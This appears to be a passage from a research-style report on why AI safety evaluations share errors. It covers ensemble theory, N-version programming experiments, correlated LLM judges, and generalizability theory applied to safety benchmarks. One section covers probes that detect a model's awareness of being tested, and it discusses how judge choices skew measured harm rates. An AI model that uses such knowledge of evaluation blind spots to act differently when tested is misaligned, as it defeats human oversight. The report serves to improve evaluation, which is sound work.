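In a finished suite, c has the same value in every reading, so it cancels out of the differences between readings. The spread and the standard error depend only on those differences, so neither reflects the judge's leniency. The ordinary 95% confidence interval from the tight suite's three readings runs from about 0.5% to 5.5% and excludes the true rate of 10%. The scattered suite's interval extends to about 10.5% and just includes the true rate. The scattered suite's average is no better, but its wider interval would leave the evaluators less confident in a wrong answer.

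Shared error becomes visible when its common cause varies and the truth is known. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) studies language models' rough estimates of physical, demographic and geographical quantities, and describes their shared error both as a bias and as a correlation. On any one question, a model's answers have a fixed bias that averaging can't remove. Across questions the bias varies, and the same error appears as an intraclass correlation of 0.70 to 0.95. At those values, even unlimited answers are worth at most 1.4 independent ones. Letting the models discuss and revise their estimates barely changed their accuracy. Calculating the correlation required many questions with known answers, whereas evaluators usually have one model to judge and don't know its true failure rate.

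### Why diversity is not something to maximize

Wood and colleagues extended the theory from squared error to a wide range of other error measures, and found the same structure each time:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

For squared error, "average bias" means the average of the individual squared biases, and "diversity" is the expected spread of the members' predictions. Wood and colleagues reject the idea of maximizing diversity, even though the formula subtracts it. More diversity reduces the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, and design changes that raise diversity usually alter them as well.

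Their experiments show both cases. When they added more decision trees of the same kind to an ensemble, average bias and variance stayed constant, and the entire improvement came from increased diversity. When they kept the number of trees at ten and changed their depth, bias, variance and diversity all changed, and diversity explained only about 59% of the variation in how much the ensemble improved. They also compared ensembles of small and large neural networks at recognizing handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensembles of large networks did better because each network was more accurate.

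The same can happen when a team adds an unusual but badly made evaluation. Suppose the true rate is 10% and three evaluations give 9%, 10% and 11%. The team adds a fourth that searches for suspicious keywords and gives 30%, because many harmless answers contain those words. The spread rises from 0.7 to 75.5, and the average rises from 10% to 15%, which is 5 points too high.

When all members come from one family, diversity cannot exceed the average variance, so at best it cancels the variance and leaves the bias. Wood and colleagues found nearly this result with California house prices, where an ensemble of 30 unrestricted trees had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias.

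### Why voting is different

Some suites score each evaluation as pass or fail and take the majority result. The identity for averages doesn't apply to majority votes, and disagreement among the evaluations can make the majority result less accurate than the average evaluation.

Suppose a company accepts only models that fail less than 9% of the time. The straddling suite's average of 10% correctly rules the model out. But two of its three readings, 2% and 8%, are below the limit, so a majority vote accepts the model. The third reading is far above the limit, but the vote counts only that it is above, not by how much.

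Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, worked out what replaces the identity when there are two possible verdicts:

error of the vote = average individual error − good diversity + bad diversity

Dissent from the majority is *good diversity* when the majority is right, because the individual errors do no harm, and *bad diversity* when the majority is wrong, because correct votes are outvoted. In the example with the 9% limit, two of the three evaluations are wrong and the third is correct but outvoted, so the error of the majority vote is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1.

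The two kinds of diversity can produce very different results from equally accurate voters. If three evaluations each give the wrong verdict on 40% of models and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 35% of the time. Brown and Kuncheva show that, depending on how the errors overlap, the majority could be wrong as little as 10% of the time or as much as 60%. It is wrong 10% of the time if all three evaluations are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, and exactly one is wrong otherwise. It is wrong 60% of the time if exactly two are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, so that the one correct evaluation is outvoted, and none is wrong otherwise.

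A majority vote can be wrong more often than the individual voters, even when each voter is accurate. *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble* (2021) describes three classifiers that are each wrong 10% of the time but whose majority is wrong 15% of the time, because each pair errs together on a different 5% of cases. With many voters, the majority's error rate can approach twice the average individual rate, which is also the upper limit according to *When are ensembles really effective?* (2023).

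Evaluators who see a two-to-one vote can't tell which kind of disagreement they have. Wood and colleagues prove that when each verdict is either right or wrong, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answer under every rule for combining verdicts, not only majority voting.

This helps to explain why researchers have struggled to find a measure of diversity that predicts when voting will work. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) studied ten measures and noted that the field had no accepted definition of diversity. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every group of two, three or four drawn from 30 language models answering multiple-choice questions. In every group, at least one model correctly answered a question that the best model got wrong. Yet a majority vote beat the best model in only 10% of the groups of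 three. The share rose to 19% when Kim picked the best model using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half.

One of the diversity measures that Kim tested was the share of questions on which at least one of a pair of models is wrong. It had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average error rate, so groups that scored as diverse were mostly groups of weaker models. After accounting for accuracy, Kim found that groups whose members failed on the same questions gained modestly less from voting, as expected. Beating the best member is a demanding standard, and a team that doesn't know which of its evaluations is best might reasonably settle for beating the average one.

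### Evaluations are not trained predictors

These results may not apply to safety evaluations, because developers train predictors on known answers, whereas nobody fits an evaluation to known rates of misbehavior in real use. This difference matters more for some results than for others.

The ambiguity identity still holds, because it is algebra that applies to any set of numbers and a target. Krogh and Vedelsby say that their theory holds for any type of member. But the identity requires that the evaluations estimate the same quantity and that the team averages them. The average of a sycophancy rate and a sabotage rate has no single true value to compare it with. If a team uses the worst result instead of the average, the straddling suite's result is 20%. Its squared error is then 100, well above its members' average squared error of 56. Wood and colleagues complain that people often cite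 the identity to explain why all ensembles work, when it covers only averages judged by squared error.

The split into bias, variance and covariance also holds for safety suites, because the variation between rebuilds need not come from training data. Wood and colleagues allow it to come from any random element in how the members were made, or from drawing existing members from a fixed pool. The terms are hard to estimate, however. For their neural networks, they retrained each ensemble 100 times on different portions of the data and compared the predictions with known answers. A team would have to rebuild its safety suite many times and know the true failure rate.

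Methods for creating useful diversity apply less well to safety evaluations. Brown and colleagues analyze *negative correlation learning*, which trains a group of networks together and rewards each for departing from the group's average while still fitting the known answers. Krogh and Vedelsby also want their networks to disagree, provided that individual errors don't rise. Without known answers, it is hard to check whether making an evaluation more unusual has also made it less accurate. Training also tends to move predictors toward the truth from both sides. Evaluations go through no comparable process, so bracketing is less reliable for them.

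Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks by repeatedly choosing, from 800 random inputs, the one on which the networks disagreed most, and adding it with its correct answer to the training data. The networks became more accurate than they did when trained on randomly chosen examples. Evaluators with a limited budget for human grading could likewise start with the transcripts on which their judges disagree most. But this would miss any transcript that every judge misreads in the same way, so they would also need to grade a random sample of the rest.

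## Why separately built tests miss the same failures

Giving each evaluation to a different team doesn't guarantee independent errors, even if the teams never talk to each other. Software engineers once had several teams write the same critical program separately, expecting the versions to fail independently. Experiments then showed that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, for reasons that also apply to tests.

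### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps.

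Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a single shared set could have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

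The 27 programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in versions from both universities, so distance between the teams didn't prevent shared faults. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and many were subtle mistakes of geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification.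 The programmers seem to have found the same things hard, since they gave very similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

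Despite the shared failures, groups of three versions with majority voting were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001). Some groups of three, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and gave each the original specification. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a 200-case acceptance test.

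On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. When two programs from different agent systems both failed at least once, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs). The most common mistake was again geometrical. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them.

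Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is worthwhile. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting often didn't remove faults that were common among the programs. Nearly a third of the groups of three still failed on some inputs, and those groups averaged about 416 failures each, close to the maximum of 419 for any group.

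### How independent work leads to shared misses

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers work entirely independently. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same reasoning to methods of finding faults, which are closer to safety evaluations than programs are.

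Suppose a model has some failure x, such as reporting that the accounts balance while leaving out a failed check. The *difficulty* of that failure, θ(x), is the share of all the tests that teams might have built that would miss it. If we pick two of those tests independently, both miss x with probability θ(x)². For this one failure, the tests' misses are independent. But evaluators don't know in advance which failures a model has, so they need the average over all the possible ones:

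chance that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared average is the rate at which both tests would miss a failure if their misses were independent. Since variance can't be negative, two tests built this way miss the same failure at least that often. The two rates are equal only if every failure is equally hard to catch.

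For example, suppose tests miss half of all failures 2% of the time and the other half 38% of the time. The average miss rate is 20%, so independence predicts that two tests will both miss 4% of failures. The variance adds 3.2 percentage points, making the true figure 7.2%. For more tests, the chance that all of them miss is the average of θ raised to the number of tests:

| Number of tests | All miss, if independent | All miss, with varying difficulty | Ratio |
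|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 0.40% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.003% | about 300 |

More tests still help a great deal here, but assuming they are independent becomes more misleading with each one, because a miss is evidence that the failure is hard to detect. After one test misses a failure, the chance that the failure belongs to the harder half rises from 50% to 95%, and the chance that the next test also misses it rises from 20% to 36%.

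The same thing happens when developers fix what their tests find. After one round of testing and fixing in this example, 95% of the remaining failures are hard ones, so a new team's test will catch a smaller share of them than of the original failures. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that debugging and testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones, which could be one reason so many of the faults they found were shared.

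The gap is larger still when the misses are concentrated in a few places. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, programs fail on 0.58% of inputs on average, but all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs. Two independently written programs then fail together on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

There may be failures that no team would think to test for. These have a difficulty of 1, so the chance that every test misses a failure never falls below their share of all failures, however many teams take part. Misleading omissions also have a difficulty of 1 if the tests share a judge that never notices them.

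Independence is also hard to confirm by experiment when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Evaluators looking for very rare misbehavior face a similar problem, because they will see too few failures to measure how often two tests miss the same one.

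### Doing better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that all the tests come from the same pool, so that what is hard for one team is hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each failure, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

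chance that both miss = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose method A has the miss rates from the previous example and method B has them reversed, so B misses 2% of the failures that are hard for A and 38% of those that are easy for A. Two tests, one from each method, both miss only 0.76% of failures, about a fifth of the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

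Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signaling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs. Of the students whose results they analyzed, 27 looked for the faults by reading the code and 36 by running tests. From the share of each group that missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs of people would both miss:

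| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On program 2, a tester and a code reader together miss fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. In that program, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the code readers missed. The groups differed because each had more trouble with a different kind of code. Across both programs, code readers missed 70% of the faults in code describing a train's route over sections of track and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% of the route faults and 55% of the others.

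On program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, yet the mixed pair still did better than two people using the same method. Littlewood and colleagues prove that a mixed pair always does better when the two methods differ but using either one twice would leave the same share of faults. If one method is much worse, using the better one twice may be better. The data are also limited, because each program had only eight faults and the figures for pairs were calculated by assuming that two people miss any given fault independently.

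In the accounts scenario, one test might have a judge read what the model told the user, while another has a script compare the model's report with the ledger. The script would catch an omitted check that the judge overlooks, and the judge might catch a misleading explanation that contains no wrong figures. If two teams instead each built a transcript-reading judge without communicating, there would be no particular reason to expect one judge to catch what the other misses.

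### Nine judges worth about two votes

Language models from different companies could in principle provide this kind of difference. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven model families. In the main experiment, the models read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

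The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which by Kish's formula made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. If judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, at 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent voting would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, since the judges were wrong on 9.1% of the 319 items where it occurred.

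Kohli estimates that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the 22-point gap when items are sorted into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and only 13.5% with ten groups. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, an item is difficult if many of the possible judges get it wrong, so Kohli's estimate need not contradict theirs. It suggests that most of the models' shared errors are not on items that people find ambiguous. A team that sent the most ambiguous transcripts to human graders could therefore miss many of the panel's shared errors.

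Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to err on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered the effective number of votes, to 1.94.

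More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Across four datasets, these recovered at most 11% of the accuracy gap between actual and independent voting. Another method, which weights judges according to how their errors correlate, recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

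None of the four datasets involved safety scenarios. Three test inferences between short texts, and the fourth, RewardBench, asks which of two answers is better. Judges may share fewer errors, or more, when they read long transcripts of a model using software tools. The answer key in the main experiment is also debatable, because on some items only a narrow majority of the 100 people agreed with it. On items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of their answers were "contradiction", so part of the shared error may be a shared, stricter reading of that word. But the effective number of votes was also about two on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed. The panel was right 92.7% of the time there, so it lost less accuracy, about 7 points.

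People shared fewer errors than the models did. Kohli estimates that ten annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the inference datasets. This estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. It also scores them against the majority view of the group they came from, which probably favors them.

Kohli cites a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues that found correlated errors across more than 350 language models. On some benchmarks, the models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

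Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that a model's answers to the same question share an error that averaging can't remove. This confirms, on a larger scale, the finding of the previous section's study of rough estimates. They collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas the reduction would have been at least 74% if the answers' errors had been independent.

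Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Their average errors correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with using several copies of each, but no combination beat the most accurate model. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not identify the cause. Similar training text, features of the questions, or mistakes in the answer key could produce this pattern, though an audit found too few likely mistakes in the key for them to be the main source.

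### What shared authorship adds

Knight and Leveson gave different programmers the same specification, and Kohli gave different judges the same items. Their experiments show that separate authors and judges can share errors. None of these experiments measures how many more errors safety evaluations share when one person or language model writes several of them.

The same algebra shows what would have to be measured. Let each author have their own difficulty for each failure, which is the share of that author's possible tests that would miss it. Compared with two tests by different authors, two tests by the same author both miss more often by

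extra joint misses = variance in difficulty between authors, averaged over failures

Suppose again that tests miss, on average, 2% of the easy half of failures and 38% of the hard half. Every author's tests do equally well on the easy half, but on the hard half, tests by half the authors miss 58% and tests by the rest miss 18%. Two tests by the same author then both miss 9.2% of all failures, and two tests by different authors both miss 7.2%. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss 4%. Hiring a second author removes less than half of the excess, because the rest comes from failures that are hard for authors in general. If every author had the same blind spots, a second author would remove none of the excess.

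An early experiment in N-version programming resembles the case where one person writes all the tests. Knight and Leveson describe how John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis had programmers work from separate specifications in three specification languages. One person had written all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson regarded their independence as "syntactic only". Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults in the programs, but they had not designed the experiment to test independence, so we can't tell from it how many of those faults came from the shared author. A safety team does something similar when one person writes a scenario as a chat, a multiple-choice question and a software task, because all three versions rely on the same idea of what the model might do wrong.

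The closest evidence here on scenarios written by language models is the experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which models from different companies made the same mistakes when writing programs from the same specification. Models asked to write scenarios from the same brief might likewise overlook the same kinds of misbehavior. The strength of this effect is uncertain, because a program is either right or wrong on each input, whereas there are many good ways to write a scenario. To measure it, researchers could plant known failures in a model and have several people and several language models each write at least two tests for them. They could then compare how often two tests by the same author miss the same failure with how often two tests by different authors do.

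## Which part of a test design needs more variety

A team that wants the errors of its evaluations to be less correlated could bring in new authors, write more templates, add judges or change the response format, but it probably can't do all of these at once, so it has to choose. The formula for the effective number of evaluations combines everything the evaluations share into a single correlation, so it doesn't help with the choice. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s, instead divides the variance of a score among its sources.

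A *facet* is an aspect of the test design that the evaluators could have chosen differently. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, give the example of a practical exam in which examiners watch medical students deal with people playing patients. The examiners, the patients and the medical cases are facets. If the examiners account for much of the variance in marks, they are not marking consistently. In an AI evaluation, models take the place of students, and the facets include templates, items, judges and response formats.

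### The coefficient and its error terms

Suppose a team tests several models with k templates and n items, and runs every item in every template. The plot with the failed check would be one template, and the accounts and the pharmacy's stock count would be two items. Statisticians call this a *crossed* design. It lets the team estimate a *variance component* for each source of variation:

- The *model* component measures how much the models differ when averaged over all templates and items.
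- The *template* and *item* components measure how much each template or item raises or lowers every model's score alike. Combinations of the two can also do this.
- The *model × template* component measures how much individual models depart from their usual behavior on particular templates. The *model × item* component does the same for items.
- The *residual* is whatever remains, including chance variation between runs.

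The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance between the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models:

coefficient = model / (model + (model × template)/k + (model × item)/n + residual/(kn))

It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.80.

Each interaction in the formula shrinks only with the number of levels of its own facet. Suppose one model behaves 3 percentage points better than usual whenever a plot involves a failed check. It does so in every setting, including the accounts and the pharmacy, so averaging over more settings leaves the 3 points in place. Only the model's departures on other plots can offset them, so the model × template component is divided by k, not n.

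For example, suppose the components are 4 for models, 6 for model × template, 3 for model × item and 12 for the residual, all in squared percentage points:

| Templates | Items | Model × template error | Model × item error | Residual error | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 4 | No limit | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
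| 16 | 25 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

Quadrupling either the items or the templates produces 400 scenarios, but only quadrupling the templates raises the coefficient above 0.80. If each template has its own items, the model × item term merges with the residual and shrinks as the total number of items grows, but the model × template term still shrinks only as the number of templates grows.

### Ranking models and claiming a rate

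The coefficient omits the template and item components because it concerns rankings, and an error common to all models cancels in the difference between two scores. That error doesn't cancel when the team makes an absolute claim, a rate for a single model. For such claims, Tavakol and Brennan add the facets' variance to the error. The result is the *phi coefficient*, which in this design has three extra error terms: template/k, item/n and (template × item)/(kn).

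Interactions between models and templates contribute to the error both when estimating a model's failure rate and when ranking models. Suppose two models fail 4% and 2% of the time, and a template lowers only the first model's measured rate, by 3 percentage points. The measured rates are then 1% and 2%, so the first model's rate is wrong and it is incorrectly ranked as safer than the second.

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) shows the difference with real models. Zhang collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each response under twelve prompts. The prompts all defined harm in the same way but differed in wording, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether they asked it to assess a response claim by claim or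 as a whole.

The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% under one prompt to 37.5% under another. Even among prompts of the same type, changing only the wording shifted this rate by up to 20 points. GPT-4.1's rate shifted by only 2.1 points. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so it's unknown which prompt gave the most accurate rate.

The order of the models changed much less than their rates did. The rank correlation between pairs of prompts (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the orders are identical) averaged 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt. The order changed mainly among models with similar rates. For instance, GLM-5 had more harmful responses than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all six claim-by-claim prompts, but fewer under two of the prompts that asked for one overall assessment.

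Zhang doesn't calculate variance components, but the prompts and models form a crossed design, so we can estimate them from the published rates. If we treat the twelve prompts as interchangeable, about 72% of the variance comes from the models, 15% from the prompts and 12% from the interaction. With a single judge prompt, the coefficient is 0.85 for ranking these models and 0.72 for stating their rates. A rate based on one prompt is typically about 5.4 points away from the average over many such prompts. Averaging over four prompts would halve that distance, but the average could still be wrong if all the prompts share a bias.

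Much of the interaction in these data changes the size of the gaps between models but not their order. A stricter prompt adds many points to the score of a model with many borderline responses, but few to that of a model that nearly always refuses. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were 10 points apart under one prompt and 32 under another. A team could therefore trust the order of those two models while knowing little about the size of the difference.

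### Framings in a probe for evaluation awareness

The dominant facet can be something researchers don't usually think of as a choice. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method for detecting evaluation awareness from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers record the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The difference, called a probe, is a direction in activation space. The model's score is how well the probe separates new test prompts from new ordinary ones. Earlier studies compared these scores across models and asked whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

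The method doesn't specify how to word the announcement. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as real use, and crossed them to make 36 pairs. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in each framing. In this report's terms, each framing is a template.

Across four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found that the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on which two framings were contrasted. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. For example, when one framing described a trial that human supervisors were monitoring, larger models scored higher if the other described an agent in the middle of a job (+0.94) but lower if it described a private everyday chat (−0.82). Two earlier studies had published correlations with opposite signs, and both values lie within Noël's range.

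Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from the models. With one pair of framings and one sample of items, the generalizability coefficient was 0.018, and the coefficient for absolute scores was 0.014. Noël then used the formula above to project what more data would do:

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| One pair of framings, one sample of items | 0.018 |
| One pair of framings, unlimited items | 0.021 |
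| Unlimited framings, items as in the study | 0.541 |

Adding items barely helps because the model × framing component was 13.4 times as large as the model × item component. Adding framings helps a great deal, but even an unlimited number would leave the coefficient below 0.80 because the model × item error would remain. After adding enough framings, a researcher would also need more items, so the facet that most needs variety can change as a suite grows.

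Crossing also makes a set of framings look more varied than it is. The 36 pairs came from only twelve texts, each used in six pairs. Noël took this into account and calculated a coefficient of 0.257 for the full design, whereas treating the pairs as 36 separate draws would have given 0.629. A safety team that combines six plots with six user personas has the same problem, because its 36 templates contain only six plots.

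These components come from four small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, so they are very uncertain. Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The model × framing component was again the larger of the two interactions, by a factor of 7.7 for Qwen3 and 2.1 for OLMo-2. The coefficient for a single pair of framings was 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. Noël estimates that ten framings would be enough to raise the OLMo-2 coefficient to 0.80. The need for more framings seems fairly general, although the number needed seems to vary between model families.

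Noël tested a choice unrelated to framing by writing twelve versions of the analysis code, all consistent with the published description of the method. The versions differed in details such as which layers and which parts of the text to include. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

All the probes were also scored on the same 400 items. The test items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary items were real user requests, so a classifier that only counted words could separate them almost perfectly. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the multiple-choice format. Averaging over more framings can't remove this flaw, because all 36 pairs share it.

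### Judges

When a test suite uses language models as judges, the judge may limit how far error can fall. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks in which a judge scores the quality of each answer from 0 to 5. Nine judge models scored up to 42 "systems", each a model with a particular prompt setup, on items from three public benchmarks, and 59 systems on a set of specially selected items.

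The system × judge component of the error is divided by the number of judges, so with one judge it remains in full no matter how many items are added. On items from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the coefficient could never exceed 0.60 with a single judge. Reaching 0.80 with thirty items would have taken 25 judges.

Both figures depend on which judges a team could plausibly have used. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the limit for MT-Bench rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. The other three sets of items then had limits above 0.80 even with a single judge. Excluding bad judges reduced the error with fewer judges than averaging over them would have required.

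Better instructions can also reduce the interaction itself. When Anand replaced a generic scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers on the same MT-Bench prompts, the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers, instead of giving a score, almost eliminated the interaction and raised the single-judge limit to 0.986. But systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so evaluators have to show each pair in both orders. Pairwise judgments also produce only a ranking, so a safety team could not use them to measure how often either model misbehaves.

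*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines uncertainty in an average score, which matters more for absolute claims. On 141 prompts and responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of that uncertainty. The judges' disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%, so the benchmark needed more judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that needs no judge, 72.2% of the uncertainty came from differences between questions within the same subject category, so the exam needed more questions.

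The wording of the judge's prompt contributed less than 0.5% on AILuminate, which seems to contradict Zhang's swings of 20 points. The difference may be partly because Zhang used only one judge. In Messing's data, the interaction between prompt and judge contributed 12.4%, so a new wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these changes largely canceled across judges. With only one judge, this interaction looks like an effect of the wording itself.

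The items also differ. About 94% of the AILuminate responses were rated safe, and most were clear cases. In Zhang's study, the harmful rate varied across prompts by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other category. Defining harm more precisely for copyright might help more than averaging over many prompts.

Repeating the same judgment is usually a poor use of money. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only about 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

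Repetitions can also give a false impression of consistency. In Anand's first run, the online service that supplied the judges returned stored replies, so 99.8% of the repeat judgments were exact copies. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Formats and benchmarks

The most direct evidence on safety suites comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a pre-registered study that tested six models on four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. The main analysis used 60,112 scored responses.

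In a further experiment, which was exploratory but had a design fixed before data collection, five models answered the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Scores on the safety benchmarks were higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so each gap reflects both the format and the scoring method.

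For sycophancy, the gap also varied widely between models:

| Model | Non-sycophantic, multiple choice | Non-sycophantic, open-ended | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | 14.3 |

The gains ranged from 2.9 to 32.9 points, so GPT-5.2 came first in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. If every model had gained 19.6 points, the format would have changed the scores but not the ranking. A suite of only multiple-choice tests would consistently produce the first of these two rankings, and adding more of them would not reveal the second.

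A facet such as the scaffold can have almost no average effect and still matter a great deal for individual models. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. Averaged over models, it changed the sycophancy score by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An evaluator who looked only at the average would see no need to test this scaffold.

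Facets can also overlap. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points, but splitting up the questions usually removed the multiple-choice options before the copies of the model saw them. When Gringras put the options back on a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses. The change in format therefore probably caused part of the drop that seemed to come from the scaffold.

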